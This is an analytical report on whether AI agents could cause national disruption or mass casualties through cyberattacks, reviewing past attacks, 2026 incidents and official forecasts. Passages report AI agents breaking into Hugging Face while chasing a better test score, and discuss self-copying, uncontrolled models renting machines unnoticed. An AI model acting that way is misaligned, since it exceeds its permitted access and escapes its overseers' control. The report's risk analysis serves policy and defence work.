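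The practical case for the new category is stronger, because planning for such attacks doesn't require proof that an agent is hostile. CNAS wants Congress to give the government's AI testing centre legal authority to evaluate models before release. It also wants the Commerce Department to work with industry to identify computers around the world that a self-copying model could use. Tighter identity checks on the services agents use most would make it harder for an agent to rent machines unnoticed, which is the route Aguirre fears. CNAS also proposes an FBI unit to detect and stop uncontrolled AI. This might have helped in July, when a week passed between Hugging Face locking the agents out and OpenAI finding evidence that they were its own.

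## What past cyberattacks show about physical harm and deaths

None of the agents in the July incidents reached a machine that could injure anyone. The best evidence about physical harm comes from attacks by people, many of which happened before AI agents existed. Those attacks wrecked equipment, cut off electricity and heating, and delayed hospital treatment, and investigators have linked a few deaths to the delays. No cyberattack is publicly confirmed to have killed dozens of people in a single event.

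### Machinery, electricity and phone networks

| Attack | Effect | Duration | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | Perhaps 1,000 or more centrifuges destroyed | Months to replace them | None |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power | Up to six hours | None |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity lost | About an hour | None |
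| NotPetya, June 2017 | Computers wiped at companies, ministries and hospitals worldwide | Days to weeks | None confirmed |
| Kyivstar phone network, Ukraine, December 2023 | About 24 million customers without service | Several days | None |
| Heating in Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | More than 600 apartment blocks without heat | Almost two days | None |

Stuxnet destroyed an estimated 1,000 centrifuges, according to Axios' *AI will supercharge cyber weapons within two years, experts warn* (2025). The United States and Israel built a physical replica of Iran's centrifuge systems to practise on, according to Wilson, but after years of preparation they damaged only one plant.

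The 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid affected far more people but did much less lasting damage. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for both. In 2015 the hackers had been inside the power companies' networks for months before they switched off the supply. Crews drove to the substations and turned the power back on by hand, although some control centres still weren't fully working two months later. In 2016 the hackers caused another blackout and may also have been trying to damage equipment, but that part of the attack failed.

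Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 removed most of its usual reasons for restraint. Russia openly wanted to cut off Ukraine's electricity, and its hackers caused a local power cut that October. But missiles and drones did nearly all the damage to the grid. If hacking were an easy way to deprive a country of power for weeks, Russia would probably have used it more. This is some of the best evidence that physical and practical limits, not just fear of retaliation, have kept the harm from cyberattacks low. It is weaker evidence about attackers without missiles, who can't choose the easier weapon.

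NotPetya and the attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, came closer to a country-wide attack. NotPetya spread from a single supplier of Ukrainian accounting software to banks, ministries and hospitals, and then abroad. Staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand, and the shipping company Maersk rebuilt about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days. Ukraine's security service found that hackers had probably been inside Kyivstar's systems for seven months before they struck. So people have already combined access, breadth and persistence well enough to disrupt a whole country. These attacks didn't cause mass casualties, because losing office computers or phone service rarely kills anyone directly.

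### Deaths linked to attacks on hospitals

Hospitals are the main exception, because patients may die when doctors have to wait for records or test results.

The strongest official link between a cyberattack and a death comes from London. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which analyses blood samples for several large hospitals, with ransomware. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack.

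In two earlier cases, the link between the attack and the death is less certain. In September 2020, an ambulance crew in Düsseldorf had to take a seriously ill woman to another city because ransomware had disabled the nearest hospital. Her treatment started about an hour late, and she died. German prosecutors considered a charge of negligent homicide but concluded that they couldn't prove the delay had caused her death. In Alabama, a mother sued a hospital over the death of her daughter, who was born during a ransomware attack in 2019. The mother said staff had missed signs of distress because a monitoring display wasn't working. The hospital denied responsibility.

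Individual investigations will miss most deaths of this kind, because very ill patients often die anyway. Researchers at the University of Minnesota instead compared patients at US hospitals hit by ransomware with patients elsewhere. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 people covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, from 2016 to 2021. The estimate leaves out most younger patients, so the true number may be higher. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, but a later analysis found no significant rise in deaths at the infected hospitals.

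If the Minnesota estimate is right, ransomware has already killed dozens of people, about 7 to 11 a year. Those deaths came from many separate attacks, so they don't amount to a mass-casualty event, but agents could launch many attacks at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack on one hospital causes half a death on average. Attacking 200 hospitals on the same day would then cause about 100 deaths, and probably more, because ambulances would have fewer working hospitals to go to. This is an easier way to cause mass casualties than blowing up a factory, because it doesn't require control over dangerous machinery.

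### Freezers and water systems in 2026

In 2026 attackers began to reach physical equipment in large numbers. In October they manipulated the temperature controls of supermarket refrigerators in France, and the Paris prosecutor's office counted around 700 victims. Martin (2026) reported in *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* that a second wave on 2 November hit more than 50 shops in Belgium, a "limited number" in Sweden, and over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The hackers had examined the systems beforehand, according to Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026).

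The known harm from the attacks on European supermarket freezers was spoiled food. Belgium's cybersecurity centre said in early November that it didn't know who was responsible and that investigators might never find out. Without a known culprit, we can't tell whether AI played any part. Euronews' *Why are supermarket freezers being hacked across Europe?* (2026) raised the possibility that AI could make the attacks worse, which is a reasonable worry but not evidence that it already has. British intelligence officials took the threat seriously enough to start securing tens of thousands of fridges and freezers.

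The attacks on American water utilities were potentially more dangerous. US agencies had warned in April that Iranian-affiliated hackers were exploiting programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that operate pumps, valves and other machines (FBI, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). At the end of July, US officials described a coordinated attack on water systems in several states. Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026). Investigators suspected groups linked to Iran, according to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026).

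Estimates of the campaign's size grew over the following months. CISA counted more than 100 systems targeted in July, in at least 12 states, and said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026). In December, security researchers put the number of compromised US facilities in the hundreds and found that the hackers had hit thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries (McLaughlin, *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds*, 2026).

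That is strong evidence that the hacking was widespread, but the United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. If the hackers reached 500 of them, that would be about 0.3%. The percentage is a poor guide to how many people were at risk, since one city's utility may serve more people than hundreds of small ones. The hackers also targeted organisations of every size, including some with mature security programmes, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026).

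The attacks had modest physical effects. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, explains that they changed the water pressure in some towns and that officials issued boil-water notices as a precaution. She also cites a report in *The Telegraph* that hackers backed by Iran forced a British power plant to shut down for four days. The shutdown didn't affect the country's wider electricity supply. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

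The evidence of AI's involvement is better here than in the freezer attacks. The US National Security Agency (2026) and other agencies warned on 19 August that hackers were using AI-generated attack software against a common make of controller. Sabin reports that these controllers had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. But the activity the agencies described was mostly reconnaissance, development and testing, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. The agencies described people using AI to write software, a much smaller role for AI than running the whole attack as an agent.

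### From access to physical harm

An intruder who controls a plant's computers still needs to know the particular site to deliberately make something dangerous happen. Two factories may use identical controllers for different purposes, so the same command might flood a tank in one and do nothing in the other. Engineers also modify their plants and don't always update the drawings.

Freezers are easy targets partly because attackers need little of this knowledge to sabotage them. Every freezer does the same job, and the wrong temperature is enough to ruin the contents. That uniformity let the attackers hit hundreds of shops, but the harm was limited because a warm freezer isn't very dangerous. Equipment that could kill many people, such as a chemical reactor, tends to vary more from site to site and to be better protected. An attacker who wants to kill people at many sites therefore faces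 a harder problem than either the freezer attacks or Stuxnet would suggest.

Much of that protection comes from independent safety systems. In a hazardous plant, separate controllers shut down the process if the temperature or pressure passes a safe limit, whatever the main controls are doing. In 2017 hackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, in an attack researchers named Triton. An explosion or a release of toxic gas there could have killed many people. But the hackers' software contained a mistake, and the safety system shut the plant down, as it would for any fault. The US government later sanctioned a Russian state research institute over the attack.

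Triton is probably the closest a known cyberattack has come to causing mass casualties, though it hurt nobody. The plant stopped safely, which is evidence that safety systems work, but the attack is also evidence that skilled attackers can reach them. A team that made fewer mistakes might have got further. An accident would still have required a dangerous condition to arise in the plant while the safety system was disabled, and mechanical protections to fail as well.

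People can also take over from computers, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015 and American water utilities did in 2026. But manual operation takes staff who know how to do it, and many organisations can't keep it up for long. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The others might manage partly, or at lower output. None of the attacks on Ukraine's electricity and heating in the table lasted longer than 48 hours, so they are a poor guide to how well operators would cope with a week-long attack.

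Repair matters because deaths depend heavily on how long a service is out. On 28 April 2025 a technical failure cut off electricity across mainland Spain and Portugal. Nearly everyone had power again within a day, and news reports linked fewer than ten deaths to the blackout. In February 2021 about 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas lost power during a severe winter storm, some of them for several days. The state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from hypothermia. The Iberian blackout affected several times as many people, but it was shorter and the weather was mild.

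Neither event was an attack, but together they suggest that a lethal attack on a power grid would have to keep the power off for days while engineers tried to restore it. Extreme weather would make deaths more likely. Physical damage could prolong the outage, because a utility can wait more than a year for a new large transformer. An outage could kill hundreds of people without reaching the whole country.

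### AI and the shortage of industrial expertise

OT specialists mostly agree that AI is weakening the first of these protections, the need for expert knowledge. Mueller told Sabin that attackers might previously have had to buy a device or study its technical manuals before they could target it. Diana Kelley of the security company Noma Security said AI now reduces the "time, cost, and expertise needed" to exploit existing weaknesses. Nick Andersen, who leads cybersecurity at CISA, made a similar point to OT operators but said the basics of defence still applied (Kauffman, *CISA executive warns OT sector*).

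*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the consultancy Booz Allen's isolated OT laboratory. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised system at the edge of the network to the industrial controls, and they adapted when something blocked them. The models also moved physical equipment, which goes further than Mythos Preview's completions of Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial system.

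Booz Allen's result makes it hard to argue that unfamiliar industrial equipment will always stop agents. But an agent that can move a machine can't necessarily make it dangerous. Eight laboratory scenarios can't represent the variety of real plants, and an isolated laboratory has no experienced operators who might notice that something is wrong. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits if customers are worried.

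Robert Lee, chief executive of the OT security company Dragos, told Wilson that the situation was not as bad as people want to imagine but "worse than most people realise". Like many specialists, he thinks AI leaders' worst-case scenarios distract from attacks that people are already carrying out with AI. He believes defenders could win, but said they would not.

Lee's company, Dragos, has examined an AI-assisted intrusion into a Mexican water utility, and it describes AI as the fastest shift yet in threats to operational technology (OT). Because Dragos sells protection against such attacks, it would profit from fear of Amodei's swarm scenario. Lee's scepticism about that scenario therefore goes against his commercial interest, which makes it worth taking seriously. He also does private work with leading AI laboratories, which gives him a better view of new models than most outsiders have.

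AI could raise the risk of a lethal attack even if it did nothing to defeat safety systems. Suppose that a human team can study two hazardous plants a year, that agents can study 50, and that each attack has a 1% chance of getting past the safety systems and causing a disaster. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

where *n* is the number of plants attacked. It is about 2% for the human team and 39% for the agents. These figures are invented, but they show how cheap expertise could make an unlikely accident much more likely by increasing the number of attempts. It would probably be an accident at one plant, though, and not a disaster across a country.

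Agents could also help defenders. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, interviewed specialists who expect AI to give security teams new ways to protect systems that are too specialised for most ordinary security tools. Defenders can also ask the people who run a plant how it works, which gives them a clear advantage. But they can't always act on what they learn, because some industrial systems "cannot simply be switched off", as Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin. Under President Biden, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic security measures at water utilities, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

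### Outages without an attacker

Software failures also show how widely disruption can spread and how systems recover, without requiring assumptions about an attacker's skill. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. It grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices, according to ABC News. Researchers later detected network disruptions at about a third of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined, but no deaths from the outage were confirmed.

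CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the computers that had already failed stayed down, and staff had to repair many of them one by one. Nearly all were working again within about ten days. Delta Air Lines took around five days to recover and cancelled roughly 7,000 flights. A country can therefore lose many important services at once through one supplier and get most of them back within days.

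The outages of November 2026 followed a similar pattern. On 12 November, Microsoft's email service began to falter and had problems for most of a day. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers involved stopped responding. The next afternoon, problems at 17 of the 22 centres that control long-distance air traffic led the US government to halt departures nationwide. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, although the Federal Aviation Administration says the halt didn't directly cause all of those cancellations. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency also had failures within the same six days.

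FBI deputy director Christopher Raia told Congress there was "no indication whatsoever" of malicious activity (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Officials blamed rushed updates, but that explanation fits some cases better than others. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a defect it had introduced in July, the air traffic problems began during work on a router, and JPMorgan blamed a software bug.

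Some experts found the official explanation for the outages plausible, but others wanted more evidence. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained that "no one has fully explained anything" (ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026)). The federal board that used to review major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, which makes it harder to use the outages to learn how a deliberate attack might spread.

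These failures probably make recovery look easier than it would be after an attack. CrowdStrike knew what it had changed and told its customers how to fix it. An attacker would try to hide the cause, might destroy the backups, and could strike again during the repairs. In February 2024, ransomware at Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the United States, disrupted pharmacies and hospitals for weeks. Change Healthcare took much longer to recover than Microsoft did, even though it was a single company with strong reasons to recover quickly.

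### What a short record can show about extremes

AI has already contributed to large-scale killing, but through weapons under human command. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials cited in press reports blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The armed forces already had missiles and orders to use them, and AI helped them choose targets faster. An agent acting alone on a computer network has no such weapons. The deaths are a serious warning about how armies use AI, but they are not evidence that agents could cause mass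 casualties by hacking.

The record of cyberattacks that leaves out such cases is short. Suppose that there has been no mass-casualty cyberattack in 25 years and that the chance of one, *p*, has been the same every year. The probability of such a quiet period is:

(1 − *p*)²⁵

If *p*, the annual risk of a disaster, is 2%, the chance of 25 years without one is about 60%. If *p* is 11%, that chance is still about 5%, and the chance of a disaster in the next ten years is about 69%. The absence of a disaster so far is therefore compatible with an annual risk close to zero or one that most governments would consider intolerable.

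Counting attacks instead of years doesn't solve the problem. The hundreds of attacks on freezers all tested almost the same thing, and a thousand more would reveal very little about chemical plants. Only a handful of attackers have tried to cause serious physical damage at a hazardous site, and some of the best-known cases are doubtful. In 2021 officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an operator had stopped a hacker from poisoning the town's water. The FBI later said it couldn't confirm that an outsider had broken in, and a former city manager thought an employee had made a mistake.

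Averages are especially unreliable when a few events cause most of the deaths. Most industrial accidents kill nobody or a few people, but in 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Several of the plant's safety systems weren't working at the time. Nobody could have predicted that toll from the previous decade's accidents, but an engineer could have seen the danger by checking how much poison the plant held and what protected the people nearby. A government would learn more about the worst a cyberattack could do by inspecting individual sites in the same way than by looking at the death tolls of past attacks.

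Past attacks are also a weaker guide if AI gives industrial expertise to attackers who don't fear retaliation. However, safety valves and hand-operated switches work regardless of the attacker's motives, and Russia's experience in Ukraine suggests that even a capable enemy at war still faces practical obstacles.

The low death toll from past cyberattacks is good evidence that a typical attack, even a damaging one, kills few people. It is much weaker evidence about a winter blackout that agents prolong for a week, or simultaneous attacks on hundreds of hospitals, because nobody has yet carried out either. A near miss could change estimates of the risk more than many ordinary attacks would. For example, agents disabling the safety systems at several hazardous plants would be far more alarming than an attack that spoiled the contents of thousands of freezers, even if nobody was hurt.

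## Official threat assessments and expert forecasts

There have been too few attacks to estimate the chance of a lethal one from past data alone. Governments have to decide now how much to spend on prevention, so they rely partly on analysts' forecasts of unprecedented events. In late 2026, British analysts thought it highly likely that AI-powered malware would hit some part of the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. None of the main official assessments gives a probability that AI agents will disrupt a whole country or kill large numbers of people.

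### How analysts reach a judgement

Intelligence analysts usually assess a threat by looking at the attacker's capability (its skills and tools), intent (what it wants to do) and opportunity (a weakness it can reach). A serious threat needs all three. For example, a state might have the ability to black out a rival's cities and access to the rival's grid, but the danger stays low while it has no wish to start a war.

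Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure and was the best placed to do it (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). He blamed British organisations for creating the opportunity, saying they had got away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades. The NCSC wrote in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want. AI therefore mostly affects attackers' capability and, by exposing old weaknesses, their opportunity.

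Starting a threat assessment by asking who wants to hurt the country works better for states and criminals than for agents that nobody directs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score, so an analyst looking for hostile intent would have found none. An agency that uses this method could overlook the kind of swarm Amodei fears.

The NCSC's analysts combine classified intelligence with academic work, information from industry and other open sources. When the agency published its May 2025 assessment of AI, the minister Pat McFadden said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. Classified intelligence may reveal what a foreign agency is planning, which no laboratory test can do. But outsiders can't check the evidence, and the public version may leave out the most worrying parts.

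British analysts express likelihood with a fixed set of terms called the probability yardstick:

| Term | Probability | Example from the NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | – |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
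| Likely | 55–75% | Attackers use AI at scale against known flaws in old technology by 2028 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | A ransomware attack on critical infrastructure with AI-powered malware by 2028 |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI makes attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027 |

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate, because analysts can rarely tell a 77% chance from a 79% one. On this scale, about three in ten events labelled "unlikely" can still be expected to happen. American intelligence agencies use a different scale, where "unlikely" means 20% to 45%.

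Analysts also rate their confidence in their estimates, based on the quality of the evidence. An analyst can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but may have little confidence when giving an unfamiliar hacking group a 50% chance of attacking. Forecasts about AI deserve less confidence than most. The NCSC warned in 2025 that "technical surprise is likely".

Officials don't always use the yardstick's terms in public. Horne said in his November speech that Britain faced "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't one of those terms, and a listener could reasonably take it to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

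### The British forecasts to 2028

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual review on 3 November 2026 alongside a separate assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (NCSC, 2026). The agency judged it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. It expected attackers over that period to use AI mainly to speed up and scale existing techniques, not to hand whole attacks over to autonomous systems, according to *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026).

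The prediction that made the headlines was about ransomware on critical infrastructure. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), a press release, said the UK was "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". In Britain, critical infrastructure includes hospitals, food supply, banks and government offices as well as power stations, so the forecast would come true if a criminal gang used AI-powered malware to lock the files of one hospital trust.

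The forecast could even be right if such malware stayed rare. Suppose criminals carry out ten ransomware attacks a year on British infrastructure, and each has a 10% chance of involving AI-powered malware. The chance of at least one such attack in two years is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

That is within the "highly likely" range, although nine in ten attacks would still use ordinary malware. A high probability of one attack on infrastructure is therefore very weak evidence about the chance of many simultaneous attacks.

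Horne listed electricity switching, sluice gates, dams, heating and refrigeration among the physical processes that depend on technology, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026). He said that leaders who failed to act would have to explain themselves when "food isn't on shelves, lights aren't on". He was urging executives to spend money, though, and did not estimate the likelihood of a national blackout.

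The review's main example of an attack on a power supply is the one on the Polish grid in December 2025, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russia's FSB security service. The attack failed, but the NCSC said it could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people in winter (Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*). That would have endangered anyone who relied on electric heating or medical equipment at home. But 500,000 people is little more than 1% of Poland's population, so even a successful attack would have been regional.

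The review measures only financial harm. It cites research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover injured no one, but it cost the company about £196 million directly, and the NCSC said it was one reason national growth was only 0.1% in the third quarter.

The agency also expects attackers to use AI more to scale up known methods than to find new vulnerabilities. AI can be good at finding new flaws. A week earlier, governments and companies had been rushing to fix two critical ones that researchers had discovered with AI in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites. But attackers often don't need new flaws, since most successful attacks in the review still used known flaws, stolen passwords or deception.

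The tone changed four weeks later, on 1 December, when the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) after two OpenAI models had solved AISI's Zero Energy range. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that didn't meet basic government standards. The NCSC also expected open-weight models to reach comparable abilities during 2027, and told organisations to repair internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)".

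The NCSC's November assessment covered the next two years but needed a significant addition within a month. The December statement doesn't contradict the assessment, because in it the NCSC was judging what models could do rather than what attackers would do. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, after the assessment had come out, so the NCSC's analysts couldn't have used the result.

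The NCSC also said the test results did not prove that AI could "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and that such attacks would probably be detectable. The December statement is therefore strong official evidence about access, but it isn't a forecast of damage.

### International, American and European assessments

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broader group than wrote any government assessment. The report, published in February, concluded that criminals and state-backed groups were already using AI, and that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Agents could automate parts of an attack but couldn't reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. They lost track of what they had done, ran irrelevant commands and failed to recover from simple mistakes.

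The report reviews published research and doesn't give probabilities for a country-wide attack or a mass-casualty event. This keeps out speculation, but it also makes the report slow to reflect sudden progress, because it can only cover results that have already been published.

Experts convened by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, argue in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term. An attacker needs only one weakness, and AI can help find it faster. Defenders have to coordinate several teams and test each repair so that it doesn't break something else, which is harder to speed up. Over the longer term, the experts think AI could favour defenders if governments and companies keep investing.

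The experts also point out that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in cyberattacks. Without a precise measure of today's ability, forecasters will struggle to say when it will reach a dangerous level. The experts compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. It took major incidents to bring about better software practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance.

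The closest thing to a joint forecast is a warning issued on 22 June 2026 by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance said advanced AI was likely to increase the cyber risk to businesses and governments over the coming months, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that the head of the G20's Financial Stability Board and China's top intelligence official have voiced similar concerns. Rival governments rarely agree about cyber threats, so this is some evidence that the worry isn't only Western. But Martin adds that the nature of the predicted transformation "remains unclear".

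US intelligence agencies came closer to describing a country-wide attack in their annual threat assessment of March 2025. They wrote that if China believed a major war with the United States was imminent, it could consider aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure, partly to cause panic and slow the movement of troops. This judgement concerns China's intent in a crisis and doesn't depend on AI. The agencies didn't estimate how many people might die.

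The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, mostly records past incidents. Its *Threat Landscape 2025* covers almost 4,900 from the year to June 2025. About 77% were attempts to overwhelm a website or service with traffic, and only about 2% of the attacks by political activists interrupted a service. These figures are useful evidence about ordinary attacks in Europe before AI agents became widespread, but they can't be used to estimate the chance of an extreme attack.

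One official document, the British government's 2023 *National Risk Register*, does cover worst cases. It put the chance of a serious cyberattack on infrastructure within two years at 5–25% and rated the impact as moderate, the middle of five levels. The rating combines deaths with economic damage and disruption, so it can't be converted into a number of deaths. No such attack happened in those two years, which was the most likely outcome at those odds. The estimate was made too early to account for AI agents.

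| Assessment | Country-wide disruption | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| UK assessment, May 2025 | Critical systems may become more vulnerable; no estimate of the effects | Not assessed, because it covers only intrusion |
| UK assessment, November 2026 | An attack on some infrastructure is highly likely; the reported judgements don't give its size | No estimate in the reported judgements |
| UK statement, December 2026 | Some company networks are at risk | Not assessed, because the tests didn't measure harm |
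| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No probability | No probability |
| US National Academies, 2026 | Security failures could matter more as essential services adopt AI | Not among the questions set for the experts |
| US intelligence, March 2025 | Possible if China expects a war | No estimate |
| EU threat report, 2025 | Counts past incidents | Not a forecast |
| UK risk register, 2023 | 5–25% over two years for a serious attack on infrastructure | Part of a "moderate" overall rating |

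Most of these documents don't mention deaths because nobody assessed them, so we can't infer that the experts thought deaths unlikely. The National Academies' terms of reference, for example, cover attack, defence, the workforce and investment, but not casualties.

Silence from an intelligence agency may be slightly more informative, because warning the public is part of its job. If there is a 10% chance that an agency privately considers a mass-casualty cyberattack likely, and a 60% chance that it would then say so publicly, its silence lowers the chance that it holds this view to about 4%. That is some reassurance about what the agency believes, but not if the agency never studied the question or keeps its worst-case assessments secret.

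### How older judgements have turned out

In May 2025, the NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. By December 2026, this forecast no longer held in the laboratory, where GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a well-secured network without human help. The forecast has held up better in recorded attacks, because people still chose the targets and supervised the agents in the campaigns that investigators have described.

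The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify because it was fully automated but happened by accident during a test, while the NCSC was predicting what hackers would do with AI. The forecast period may not be over, since "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. The agency's prediction of how attackers would work held for at least the first 19 months, but the agency was probably too cautious about what the technology could do.

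A single outcome can't prove a probability wrong. Forecasters therefore use measures such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If "unlikely" means 30%, the NCSC's score is:

(0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if the event doesn't happen

(0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it does

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The NCSC's forecast does better than that if only attacks by hackers count, but much worse if the laboratory result or Hugging Face counts. The wording of the question affects the score more than the choice between 25% and 35% does.

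Other British judgements are easier to score:

| Date | Judgement | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Sophisticated uses of AI highly likely to be restricted to well-resourced attackers | Mostly right at first, but weaker once free frameworks spread in 2026 |
| May 2025 | AI highly likely to improve existing methods, not create new ones | Right so far |
| May 2025 | More kinds of attackers highly likely to gain AI tools for intrusion by 2027 | Right |
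| May 2025 | Skilled attackers highly likely to use AI automation to evade detection by 2027 | Unclear, since the common frameworks are easy to detect |
| June 2026 | AI likely to help exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | Began within months |

The January 2024 judgement comes from an earlier NCSC assessment, and the June 2026 one from a speech that the defence think tank RUSI covered in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The agency has predicted the kind of attack well but has been less accurate about how soon it would come. In June it predicted that attackers would exploit old weaknesses at scale by 2028, and by November it was reporting a marked rise in attacks that did roughly that.

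In its December statement, the NCSC advised organisations that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, which would include its own May 2025 assessment.

The International AI Safety Report's finding about long attacks accurately described the evidence when the report came out, but made no prediction. The finding became outdated about two months later, when Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's first range. A minister who read the report in the summer and took the finding as current would have been badly misled.

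AISI also underestimated how fast agents' time horizons were growing, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The eight-month doubling time estimated in November 2025 implied an eightfold increase by November 2027. With the revised figure of 4.7 months, the same increase would come in January 2027, ten months earlier.

Warnings about harm are also harder to score because a warning can prevent what it predicts. Shortly before the NCSC's annual review, the British government announced £60 million for AI agents that detect and respond to attacks and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in infrastructure. If the spending works and no serious attack happens by 2028, the forecast will look too pessimistic even if it was reasonable. The NCSC's 2025 assessment partly avoids this problem because its judgement about critical systems applies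 only if defences lag or stay the same.

### Surveys about cyber harm

People asked about harm rather than capabilities have tended to overestimate it. In 2014 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked more than 1,600 technology experts whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would cause a nation "widespread harm", defined as significant loss of life or losses of tens of billions of dollars. About 61% said yes.

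No single attack clearly met that description. NotPetya came closest on cost, at around $10 billion, but its victims were spread over many countries. No cyberattack caused a significant loss of life in the sense the question probably meant. One could argue that the majority was right by counting years of trade-secret theft as one attack, but that would be a very loose reading of the question.

A World Economic Forum survey published in January 2023 found that 93% of cybersecurity leaders and 86% of business leaders thought global instability was likely to lead to a catastrophic cyber event within two years. The attacks on Kyivstar and Change Healthcare that followed were serious, but it would be an overstatement to call either a global catastrophe. The most widespread disruption of the period was caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update, which was an accident.

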